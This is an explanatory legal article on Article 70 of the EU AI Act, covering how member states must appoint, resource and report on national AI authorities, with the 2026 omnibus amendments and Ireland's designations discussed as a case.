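# Article 70 of the EU AI Act: the duty to appoint national AI authorities

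## What is Article 70, and what does each paragraph say?

Article 70 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires each of the 27 member states to appoint the public authorities that apply the Act on its territory. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are those with sensitive uses or those that serve as safety components of regulated products. It also regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models on which developers build chatbots and many other applications. Under Article 70, each state must name one authority as its single point of contact, give its authorities enough money and staff, and report on both to the European Commission. The text now in force dates from 27 July 2026, when amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect.

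### Why a directly applicable law needs national authorities

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without having to be written into national law. A maker of hiring software has the same duties in Portugal as in Latvia. But the Act does not specify which national authority may demand the company's documents, and national law has to supply part of that authority's powers. In June 2025, in the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, told governments that a large part of supervision would happen at national level, so they had to appoint authorities, empower them where necessary and lay down rules on penalties. *Recital 153* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's preamble, also gives member states "a key role" in applying and enforcing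 it.

National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, described this arrangement as a hybrid. Marcelin also reported that researchers worry the national part still dominates and could make enforcement uneven across the Union.

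The omnibus has since moved the boundary towards Brussels. Under the new Article 75(1), set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office has exclusive competence over two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system;
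- systems that constitute a very large online platform or search engine, or that form part of one.

The first group excludes some systems, such as AI in regulated products and AI for the administration of justice, which national authorities still supervise. The AI Office has exclusive competence over a system's users only where they are its provider or belong to the provider's undertaking. So if a city council uses a chatbot that a laboratory built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the laboratory and a national authority supervises the council.

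National authorities also have a role in the areas the AI Office supervises. An authority that suspects a breach there can send a reasoned request through its state's single point of contact, and the AI Office then has four months to reply whether it will act. National authorities must also assist the AI Office with inspections, and may carry out inspections on its behalf. A member state with no functioning authority therefore leaves a gap in the AI Office's supervision as well as its own.

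### The two kinds of authority

The Act uses "national competent authority" for two kinds of body, which are easiest to tell apart by when they act.

A notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that test AI systems before they reach the market. It does not test the systems itself. Once the authority has designated an organisation and notified the Commission and the other member states, the organisation becomes a "notified body" and can check high-risk systems against the Act's requirements. Of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to the omnibus text in the Official Journal of the European Union. The rest of their work concerns AI in regulated products.

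A market surveillance authority acts once a system is on sale or in use. According to Marcelin's summary, it can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Most companies and complainants will deal with this authority.

### The nine paragraphs

The consolidated text of *Article 70* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, uses "shall" for duties and "may" for permissions. The numbers below are its paragraph numbers.

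1. Each member state must have one or more authorities of each kind, whether it creates new bodies or names existing ones, and these must use their powers independently and impartially. The state may give the tasks to a single body or divide them among several.
2. Each member state must tell the Commission which authorities it has chosen and what each one does, and must publish their electronic contact details. It must also make one market surveillance authority its single point of contact, and the Commission must publish a list of these contact points.
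3. Each member state must give its authorities adequate money, staff, technical means and infrastructure, including enough permanently available experts. It must reassess those needs every year.
4. The authorities themselves must take appropriate cybersecurity measures.
5. The authorities must also respect the confidentiality rules in Article 78.
6. Every two years each member state must report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The Commission must pass the reports to the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, for discussion and possible recommendations.
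7. The Commission must help national authorities exchange experience.
8. National authorities may give guidance and advice on the Act, above all to smaller companies. If the advice concerns an area that other EU law covers, they must consult the authorities responsible for that law, "as appropriate".
9. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, supervises EU institutions and agencies that fall under the Act.

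Article 70 places duties only on public bodies, not on companies. Most of these duties fall on the member state rather than on the authority. If an authority has too few experts, its government, not the authority, has breached paragraph 3. The article gives only two outright permissions: paragraph 1 lets the state organise the work as it sees fit, and paragraph 8 lets authorities give advice.

### Sharing experience and giving advice

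Paragraph 7 is a single sentence that prescribes no meetings or timetable and does not oblige national authorities to share anything. The natural forum for exchanges is the AI Board. According to the research that Marcelin cites, the Board advises and coordinates: it helps national authorities cooperate, spreads expertise among them and offers guidance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, national authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases through a set procedure, the "one-stop shop". Paragraph 7 contains no such procedure. If authorities in two states read the Act differently, it gives the Commission a reason to bring them together but no means of settling the disagreement.

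Paragraph 8 matters more to companies, especially those without a legal department. It lets an authority explain the Act before anyone has broken it. The authority has to take account of guidance from the AI Board and the Commission, again "as appropriate", which should limit contradictory advice from different member states. An authority planning to advise on AI in medical devices, for example, should first consult the national authority that supervises those devices. The paragraph does not give companies a right to an answer, or protect a company that followed the advice and turned out to be wrong.

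The omnibus replaced paragraph 8 in 2026, changing only a few words. The 2024 wording, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reprints, singled out small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups. The new version adds small mid-cap enterprises ("SMCs"), companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The legislators reasoned, in the recitals published in the Official Journal of the European Union, that such companies grow faster and innovate more than smaller ones but face similar administrative burdens, and then suddenly become subject to the rules for large enterprises.

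Extending paragraph 8 to mid-caps seems to have little legal effect, because the paragraph already allowed authorities to advise anyone, and the words "in particular" only indicate which companies they should consider first. The same extension has more effect elsewhere in the omnibus. For example, mid-caps may now file simplified technical documentation. The Act caps fines at either a fixed sum or a share of turnover, and the lower figure now applies to mid-caps, except in fines for practices that the Act bans.

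The European Commission also offers advice through a help desk and an information platform for the Act, both opened in October 2025 (*Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, is an example of national guidance that answers common questions about the 2026 changes in plain language.

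### When the provisions began to apply

The Act began to apply in stages, and its provisions on national authorities did not all start on the same date. The dates below follow the amended *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 28 | Notifying authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 70 | Appointment of national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
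| Article 74 | Market surveillance | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 77 | Powers of fundamental rights authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | High-risk systems, by use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | High-risk systems, as or in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Paragraph 2 of Article 70 sets 2 August 2025 as the deadline only for publishing the authorities' contact details, though people often cite it for the deadline to appoint them. The appointment deadline comes from Article 113, which made all of Chapter VII, including Article 70, applicable on the same day. *The AI Act* (Zenner, 2024), a catalogue of 88 national responsibilities under the Act, lists a fixed date for publication but "no concrete time frame" for designation beyond the day the chapter began to apply. Viola's letter for the European Commission did not make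 this distinction and cited paragraph 2 for a duty to notify the authorities by 2 August 2025.

In practice the two readings lead to the same place. A state cannot publish contact details for an authority it has not chosen, and from 2 August 2025 a state without authorities was in breach on either view. A week earlier most states were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*

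The Act's staggered start dates have some odd results. Its first bans applied from 2 February 2025, six months before any state had to have an authority to enforce them. States then had to have market surveillance authorities in place a year before Article 74, the main provision on those authorities' work, took effect. According to Zenner, states had to list their fundamental rights authorities (existing bodies, such as equality bodies, with special powers under the Act) under Article 77 by 2 November 2024, twenty-one months before that article applied.

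The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The omnibus delayed both dates, and its recitals list the late establishment of national authorities and missing technical standards among the reasons. The amended paragraph 8 has applied since 27 July 2026.

### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted text

The Commission's original 2021 proposal set out a simpler structure for national authorities in Article 59. Each state would appoint one "national supervisory authority", which would act as both notifying authority and market surveillance authority. A state could appoint more than one authority only for organisational and administrative reasons, which it would have to explain to the Commission. According to a working paper of the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU law, the supervisory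 authority would also coordinate the state's work under the Act, serve as the Commission's single contact and represent the state on the AI Board.

The adopted Act has no such office. Paragraph 1 requires at least two roles but lets each state decide how many bodies fill them, and Article 70 doesn't require states to justify having several. The old office's functions were divided. A market surveillance authority took over the contact role. A draft by the Council of the European Union (2022) gave the seat on the Board to "one representative per Member State", and under the final text that person can come from any suitable public body. This gives governments more flexibility, but the drawback is mostly for companies, which may find several authorities behind one contact point.

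Article 70 also requires states to report on their authorities' resources less often, every two years instead of every year as in the proposal. The only annual duty left is in paragraph 3, which requires each state to review its own needs but not to report the result. The adopted text is stricter in other respects. It adds an explicit duty of independence, where the proposal covered only objectivity and impartiality, and it adds data protection and cybersecurity to the expertise that staff must have.

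After several member states raised concerns, the Council of the European Union (2022) extended the period for setting up notifying authorities and the governance structure to twelve months in another 2022 draft. The final law kept that period, which is why the deadline fell in August 2025. According to European Sources Online, the law was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July.

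## Which authorities must a member state appoint?

Every member state must appoint at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. One body can in principle hold both roles, because the last sentence of Article 70(1) lets "one or more designated authorities" carry out the tasks (AI Act Service Desk). Recital 153 allows member states to appoint "any kind of public entity" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). In April 2026, the contact points listed on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* included Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection office and an Irish government minister.

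The main obstacle to combining the roles is Article 28(5), which bars a notifying authority from doing the work of conformity assessment bodies or selling consultancy. (*Article 28 Notifying authorities*, a page by the Swedish security consultancy Springflod, reprints the 2024 text.) Ordinary market surveillance seems compatible with this, since an authority that investigates a system already on sale is not certifying it for the maker. But under Article 43(1), when a biometric system needs outside assessment and is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority for that field acts as the notified body. If it were also the notifying authority, it would be doing work that Article 28(5) forbids, and supervising itself. A government could argue that Article 43(1) is a special rule that overrides the general one. The safer reading is that one body may hold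 both roles for most AI systems, but not all.

### The notifying authority

Article 28(1) requires the notifying authorities of all member states to cooperate in developing the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring conformity assessment bodies. Article 28(2) lets a state give the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which already checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers under a 2008 regulation. A state that does this still needs a notifying authority, because Article 28(2) does not cover designation and notification.

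Many certifiers are already designated under EU product law, for example for medical devices. The omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two paragraphs to Article 28 that apply to them. Under Article 28(8), they can file a single application and go through a single assessment for both the product law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for this. Under Article 28(9), the authority that designates certifiers under the product law is also the notifying authority for this joint procedure, unless the state names another.

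Paragraph 9 looks like a partial safety net for states that have appointed no authority. It doesn't help a company that wants to certify only biometric systems, because no product-law authority covers such a company. Certifiers already designated under product law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then, they may assess high-risk AI in the products they are designated for, if their existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence.

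### How Article 74 narrows the choice of market surveillance authority

Article 74 assigns several groups of high-risk systems to existing authorities. The omnibus did not amend it, and the European Commission's *Article 74* gives the text in force.

**Regulated products.** Section A of Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. For high-risk AI in these products, the default authority is the one that already oversees the product (Article 74(3)). A state may choose another authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination with the product authority. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, a chapter of a legal commentary, point out that neither the article nor the recitals explain which circumstances are appropriate. In practice, this gives governments a lot of discretion.

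The group shrank in 2026, when the omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, whose products are mostly outside the AI Act. Machinery law now governs the AI safety component of an industrial robot, for example. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

**Financial services.** By default, the financial supervisor of a bank, insurer or other regulated financial institution oversees the high-risk systems that the institution supplies or uses, but only where the system is "in direct connection" with the financial services (Article 74(6)). Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou find two possible readings of this condition. Recital 158 suggests that any system a supervised institution provides or uses is enough, while the article's own wording suggests that the activity must be financial too. On the first reading, the banking supervisor would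 oversee a bank's recruitment software. On the second, whoever supervises other employers would oversee it.

Under Article 74(7), a member state may again choose a different authority in "appropriate circumstances", if coordination is ensured. National supervisors of banks in the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the banking supervision system led by the European Central Bank (ECB), should also report to the ECB any findings relevant to its supervision.

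**Police, borders, courts and elections.** Article 74(8) leaves member states the least choice. It covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes, and biometric systems used for those purposes. The state must appoint either a data protection authority or another body designated under the same conditions, set out in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement. Those conditions mainly concern independence. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, the Commission's 2021 proposal would also have let states appoint the authorities that supervise police and border agencies, but Parliament and the Council removed that option. Market surveillance must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

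Article 74 names no particular authority for hiring, education, most public benefits or critical infrastructure, so the member state chooses one. The state also chooses who enforces the bans on certain AI practices, because the three default rules cover only high-risk systems. If a bank used a banned form of social scoring, for example, Article 74(6) would not send the case to the banking supervisor. A careful government would therefore expressly assign enforcement of the bans to an authority.

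A government that wants one market surveillance authority for everything can use the exceptions for products and finance. It cannot avoid Article 74(8), so the single authority would have to be its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. If a government follows every default, it ends up with dozens of authorities. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS counted the regulators for 38 categories of products among the candidates. Its total is better read as an estimate of what the defaults could produce, since states can depart from many of them.

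### What powers the authorities get

Most of a market surveillance authority's powers come from an older law on product safety checks, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies it to AI by treating every AI system as a "product", and companies or public bodies that use a system as "economic operators". Under Article 14(4) of the 2019 regulation, each state must give its authorities at least the power to:

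- demand documents, technical data and access to embedded software;
- inspect without warning and enter business premises;
- obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them;
- order a company to correct a breach, and restrict, withdraw or recall the product if it does not;
- impose penalties.

National law may let an authority use these powers directly, through another public body or only with a court's approval. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against them. Once an authority in one state has found a product non-compliant, authorities in other states must presume the same unless their own investigation shows otherwise, so a decision by one small regulator can affect sales across the Union.

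The AI Act also gives authorities access to the data sets a provider used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. To get the source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess the system against the Act's requirements, and that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Authorities may also carry out inspections "remotely". The Act does not define this term, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think it may allow authorities to act from another country.

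### Systems that national authorities do not supervise

The 2024 wording of *Article 75* gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The omnibus made these powers exclusive to the Office and extended them to corporate groups and very large platforms.

Four exceptions keep systems built on a provider's own model under national supervision:

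- AI related to products under the laws in Annex I;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- systems *provided by* law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, with a reference to Article 74(6);
- AI for the administration of justice.

The third exception depends on who provides the system. If an AI laboratory builds a credit-scoring tool on its own model and sells it to a bank, the exception does not seem to apply, so the AI Office supervises the laboratory and the banking supervisor supervises the bank. The fourth exception covers courts but not elections, although Article 74(8) groups the two together. None of the exceptions applies to AI in the very large platforms and search engines.

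The AI Office also receives reports of serious incidents involving the systems it supervises, and it is responsible for any outside assessment those systems need before sale. It must have notified bodies do that assessment, so it still relies on the national notifying authorities that designate them.

Under Articles 70(9) and 74(9), the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions and agencies, except the Court of Justice acting in its judicial capacity. If an EU agency and a national police force use the same software, the Supervisor oversees the agency and a national authority oversees the police. According to the omnibus recitals, the AI Office's new competence does not cover systems that EU institutions supply or use. Member states do not have to appoint the Supervisor, and appointing it would not count towards the minimum number of authorities each must have.

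### The single point of contact

The single point of contact must be a market surveillance authority, so a body that is only a notifying authority does not qualify. Article 70(2) barely describes the contact point's role. Recital 153 describes it as a contact for the public and for counterparts in other member states and at EU level. The omnibus added one specific task, which is forwarding national authorities' requests to the AI Office and sending back the Office's replies (Article 75(2a)).

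Germany's contact point is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks. It has published its own list of the contact point's tasks in *Single Point of Contact*. It collects the tasks and contact details of the German authorities, publishes them and notifies the Commission of them. It deals with the AI Office, the AI Board and other member states, and processes the information they send. It also files reports required under the Act when the responsible authorities don't file them directly. An earlier version, *Single point of contact*, added that the new government or the legislature could decide otherwise.

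Nearly all of this is coordination. Neither the list nor Article 70 lets the contact point give orders to another authority or decide which of two authorities should take a case, though its position may still give it influence. According to the European Commission's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office asked each state for one technical-level representative from the contact point, plus a substitute, for the AI Board's sub-group on market surveillance. A financial supervisor with its own AI cases may therefore have to rely on a colleague from another authority to raise them there.

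Article 70(2) requires every member state to name a contact point, although the European Commission describes this as a duty for states with several market surveillance authorities. The difference is small because a state with one authority has only one candidate, but it must still notify the Commission of its choice. Under the 2019 regulation, states also have a "single liaison office", which represents the coordinated position of all their product authorities. The contact point and the liaison office are legally separate, though a state could give both jobs to the same body.

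### Fundamental rights authorities

Article 77 required member states to publish a list of their fundamental rights authorities by 2 November 2024. Being on this list does not by itself make a body a national competent authority. However, a data protection authority can be on the list and also be a market surveillance authority under Article 74(8).

It is uncertain which other bodies belong on the list. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, ask whether the article covers only bodies set up under EU law or any public body that protects rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They prefer the broader reading, which would better serve the Act's aim of protecting those rights. The Austrian government, in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that a body's supervisory or enforcement powers over fundamental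 rights must come from national legislation. On that view, listing an advisory body would not give it enforcement powers.

The omnibus changed how these bodies obtain documents, as the two versions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* show. Under the 2024 text, they could request any documentation kept under the Act on high-risk systems in Annex III, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they must request it from that authority, which has to grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, first get the material from the company or user. The new wording covers "any information or documentation" and no longer mentions Annex III, which partly addresses Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler's complaint that the power was too narrow. They had also criticised the lack of any duty to tell these bodies about possible breaches. The new duty to exchange information "where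 necessary" may help, but it does not require automatic notice.

If the documents do not show whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the body can make a reasoned request for the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.

So fundamental rights authorities now depend on market surveillance authorities for both documents and tests. In a state that has not appointed the relevant market surveillance authority, an equality body has nobody to send its Article 77 request to. It can still question companies directly if other laws give it that power, but Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that the EU's equality directives do not specify investigatory powers for these bodies.

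### What the Commission asked governments to explain

On 26 June 2025, five weeks before the deadline, the European Commission sent a letter from Roberto Viola to all 27 permanent representations in Brussels, with the subject line "Courtesy reminder about upcoming obligations under the AI Act". In the annex, the Commission asked each government to list all its authorities and the scope of each one's competence, identify the single point of contact, and say where it had published this information.

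The European Commission also asked any state that departed from the default for products or financial services to explain why the circumstances were "appropriate" and how the state would ensure coordination. For police, borders, courts and elections, the Commission wanted the national legal provisions showing that the chosen authority qualified under Article 74(8). It also asked about the legal basis for the authorities' investigative powers, any delegation to an accreditation body, and the notifying authority's staffing and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

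Article 70(2) requires states to communicate only the identity and tasks of their authorities, so the request for justifications in the letter goes beyond the provision's wording. That request concerned why states had bypassed the existing specialised authorities, whereas the 2021 proposal would have required them to explain why they had several authorities.

The Commission evidently expected delays. Governments without a finished law were to describe the steps they had taken and those that remained, the expected date of adoption, and anything in their "legislative, administrative or political context" that might affect it.

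### A worked example

Norvia, an invented member state, has to supervise four high-risk systems after the postponed rules begin to apply. None of the systems is built on its provider's own general-purpose model.

| System | Market surveillance authority | Rule | Other choices open to Norvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device that detects tumours in scans | Medicines agency, which already polices medical devices | Article 74(3) | Another relevant authority, in "appropriate circumstances" and with coordination |
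| Credit scoring by a bank | Banking supervisor | Article 74(6) | Another relevant authority, on similar terms (Article 74(7)) |
| Police face recognition on recorded footage | Data protection authority | Article 74(8) | Only a body designated under the same conditions |
| Recruitment tool that ranks applicants | Labour inspectorate | Article 70(1) | Any suitable public body |

Norvia also needs a notifying authority. Its health ministry already designates the certifiers of medical devices, so under Article 28(9) it takes on the joint procedure for those certifiers unless Norvia decides otherwise. Norvia should make the ministry or another body responsible for certifiers of biometric systems. The data protection authority would be a poor choice because it may have to act as notified body for the police system. Any of the four authorities in the table could be the single point of contact,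 but the health ministry could be only if Norvia also made it a market surveillance authority.

Suppose a rejected applicant complains to Norvia's equality body that the recruitment tool discriminates against women. The equality body asks the labour inspectorate for the technical documentation, and the inspectorate obtains it from the vendor. If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the inspectorate to organise a test of the tool.

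If the vendor is an AI laboratory that built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the laboratory. The labour inspectorate remains responsible for the employers that use the tool.

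## How independent and well resourced must the authorities be?

In the Norvia example, the police face recognition system went to the data protection authority because Article 74(8) requires stronger independence than the rest of the Act. Article 70(1) requires every national competent authority to use its powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Authorities that supervise AI for police, borders, courts and elections must also have the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data protection authorities. All of these authorities must have "adequate" resources, but the Act doesn't set a figure.

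### Two standards of independence

Under Article 70(1), the authorities must be independent so that their work is objective and they apply the Act. Their members must refrain from anything incompatible with their duties (AI Act Service Desk). Article 70(1) has no rules on who appoints the head of an authority or whether a minister may instruct that person.

Data protection law is much more specific. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "complete independence", as does Directive (EU) 2016/680, which governs personal data in policing and criminal justice. Article 74(8) of the AI Act applies Articles 41 to 44 of that directive.

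| | Article 70 of the AI Act | Articles 41 to 44 of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No express rule | Members may not seek or take them from anybody |
| Appointment | No rule | Transparent procedure, by parliament, government, head of state or an independent body |
| Term of office | No rule | At least four years |
| Dismissal | No rule | Only for serious misconduct, or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job |
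| Staff | Sufficient number and expertise | The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members |
| Budget | Adequate | Necessary for its tasks, separate and public |

A government may appoint the members of a completely independent authority, but it may not tell them how to decide a case or remove them because it dislikes their decision.

### What "complete independence" excludes

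The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2010). It concerned the authorities that monitored companies' use of personal data in Germany's federal states, the Länder. All the Länder placed these authorities under "State scrutiny", which in principle let the state government, or a body under it, influence their decisions or cancel and replace them. The European Commission argued that this breached the 1995 data protection directive, which, like the GDPR that replaced it, required "complete independence".

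Germany replied that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies they supervised. It argued that state scrutiny was the administration checking itself, not outside influence. The Court disagreed, holding that independence for a public body normally means freedom to act without instructions or pressure, and that the word "complete" rules out any outside influence, direct or indirect. The Court accepted that the governments only wanted to keep the authorities within the law, but held that the governments' ability to influence decisions mattered, whether or not they had used it.

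The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had supported the Commission in the case, said the judgment also means that an authority must not be part of government, because the government may itself be an interested party (EDPS, 2010). The stricter standard therefore excludes a minister, a unit inside a ministry and an agency whose decisions a ministry can overrule. It still allows appeals to the courts.

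The judgment is a less clear guide to Article 70(1), which lacks the word "complete". There is a reasonable case that the difference is small. The Court's definition of "independence", even without "complete", already rules out taking instructions. The Court reasoned that authorities must be free from state influence to act objectively and impartially, and Article 70(1) requires both objectivity and impartiality. Like data protection law, the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights.

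The main argument for a weaker standard is Article 74(8), which applies the directive's conditions in a few sensitive areas. The legislators would have had little reason to add those conditions if every authority already had to be completely independent. Recital 153 also allows states to appoint any kind of public entity, and the Act relies on product authorities that include parts of ministries, such as the Marine Survey Office in Ireland's Department of Transport. The weaker reading seems more likely to be right, but a minister's order to drop a particular investigation would still be hard to reconcile with Article 70(1).

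### Ireland's minister

Ireland's first designations were a hard test of the weaker wording. The *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025) made the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment a market surveillance authority, a notifying authority and the single point of contact. Peter Burke, who held that office, also signed the regulations. According to Lynch and Davis's briefing for the Irish parliament, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the systems under Article 74(8) went to the Data Protection Commission. The minister therefore only had to meet the standard in Article 70(1).

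The minister could arguably serve as contact point, because Article 70 does not expressly exclude members of a government and a contact point mostly passes on information, which leaves little room for bias. But a minister for enterprise has a political interest in attracting technology companies, and would be poorly placed to judge a complaint about AI in the minister's own department. This objection is stronger for the market surveillance role, which includes deciding whom to investigate.

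Ireland has since replaced the minister as contact point. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 21 July 2026, created a national AI Office, Oifig IS na hÉireann, separate from the Commission's AI Office. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought almost all of the Act into effect on 31 July. The office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from Ireland's Medical Council, according to the department's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). A chairwoman and board were appointed within days, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

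The Irish office is more independent than a minister, but less so than a data protection authority. Section 9 of the Irish Act makes it independent "subject to this Act" and requires it to have regard to government policy. Under section 11, the minister can direct it in writing to comply with the government's AI policies. According to Lynch and Davis, these directions cannot concern fines or the office's work in coordinating authorities, helping them share information and giving them access to expertise. They can still cover tasks such as promoting innovation and raising public awareness. Both houses of parliament must receive a copy of any direction.

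The minister could also choose the first board, and the office needs two ministers' approval to appoint staff. These arrangements would probably fail the test in *Commission v Germany*. They are easier to defend under Article 70(1), because the directions concern general policy and cannot decide a case against a company.

The reform also created a problem under Article 70(2), which requires the contact point to be a market surveillance authority. An earlier draft of the Irish Act made the office one, but the final Act did not. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the bill, concluded that Ireland would breach Article 70(2) unless the office obtained that designation. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), another law firm's commentary, reported that Parliament passed the bill without amendment.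 The Matheson commentary expected the government to make the designation by statutory instrument within weeks.

One such instrument, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), designated further market surveillance authorities. If the office is among them, the defect has been fixed. But the instrument may cover only the five other authorities that the government agreed in July 2025 to add.

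Section 42 of the Irish Act ended the minister's role as contact point but left the other two roles in place. Under the general procedure that William Fry describes, an independent adjudicator makes the finding, and a fine takes effect only once the High Court confirms it. These safeguards would not apply if a minister chose not to investigate a company, because the adjudicator hears only cases that an authority refers.

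### Extra rules for notifying authorities

Notifying authorities decide which organisations may certify high-risk AI, so they face the more specific risk of becoming too close to the certifiers. Article 28, which Springflod reprints in its 2024 version, adds three rules for them.

Under Article 28(3), a state must set up and run its notifying authority so that no conflict of interest arises with conformity assessment bodies. A ministry that owned a testing laboratory, for example, would have a conflict when the laboratory applied for designation, even if the ministry's officials acted fairly. The rule covers only conflicts with these bodies, so political influence on a notifying authority is mainly a matter for Article 70(1). Germany had wanted a similar limit on "complete independence", so that it would mean only independence from the supervised companies.

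Under Article 28(4), the people who assess a certifier may not also decide whether to notify it, so a second competent person has to look at the file. The assessor and the decision-maker can work for the same authority. Where the national accreditation body does the assessment, the two tasks are already largely separate, provided that nobody takes part in both.

Article 28(7) requires notifying authorities to have an adequate number of competent staff, with expertise "where applicable" in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. The words "where applicable" let an authority match expertise to the job, so a lawyer who checks a certifier's contracts does not need to understand neural networks. Notifying authorities must also meet the general resource duty in Article 70(3), which has a longer and less flexible list of expertise.

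### What "adequate" resources means

Under Article 70(3), resources are adequate if they allow the authorities "to fulfil their tasks effectively", so what an authority needs depends on its tasks. A small team can be adequate for an authority that oversees a handful of AI providers, but would not be for one that oversees hundreds.

The paragraph is more precise about expertise. Staff must have deep knowledge of AI, of data and how computers process it, and of cybersecurity. They must also be experts in data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and know the relevant standards and laws.

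Norvia's labour inspectorate, which oversees the recruitment tool, would use nearly all of this expertise. It needs AI and data specialists to examine how the vendor trained and tested the tool, and fundamental rights lawyers to recognise discrimination in the rankings. Data protection experts can judge whether the vendor was allowed to train on old job applications, and cybersecurity staff can check whether an outsider could manipulate the results. The inspectorate also needs someone who knows the technical standards the vendor says it followed. Health and safety expertise would matter much more for the medicines agency and its tumour detector.

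These people must be "permanently available", which is not quite the same as permanently employed. An expert on long-term secondment from a university could qualify, but a consultant whom the authority must find and hire for each investigation probably could not.

Article 70(3) is less clear about whether each authority needs its own experts in every listed field. It refers to "the national competent authorities" in the plural, which could mean each of them or all of them together. The stricter reading has a practical argument for it, because an authority without fundamental rights expertise, for example, may not notice that a case raises a fundamental rights question. But it would be very expensive in a state with many authorities. Ireland had fifteen in September 2025, including regulators for railways and utilities. If each needed specialists in all the listed fields, they would be competing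 for the same few people.

One function of Ireland's AI office is to help the other authorities get technical, legal and regulatory expertise, and Lynch and Davis suggest that this may be intended to satisfy Article 70(3). Sharing expertise seems compatible with the text if the experts are available when an authority needs them, and if each authority keeps enough in-house knowledge to ask the right questions and understand the answers.

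National authorities can also ask for help from the EU's Scientific Panel, which, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, has up to 60 independent experts. The panel serves the Commission and all member states, so it can supplement national staff but hardly replace them.

Funding is a separate difficulty. An early version of the Irish bill included a levy to fund the regulators' new work, but the government dropped it before publishing the final bill. William Fry expected funding for the sectoral authorities to remain an issue. Dropping the levy does not breach Article 70(3), because a state may fund its regulators from general taxation, but the regulators then have to compete with other spending in the national budget.

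The yearly review of resources also covers the expertise that authorities need. For example, a government might find that its authorities now need people who can test AI agents, whereas two years earlier they mostly needed people who could read documentation. Article 70(3) sets no method for this review.

### The reports to the Commission

The first reports on resources under Article 70(6) were due on 2 August 2025, and the next are due by the same date in 2027 and 2029. The duty to have authorities began to apply on the day of the first deadline, and Ireland had published its designations only four days earlier. A report that early could describe plans and budgets, but not whether they were enough in practice.

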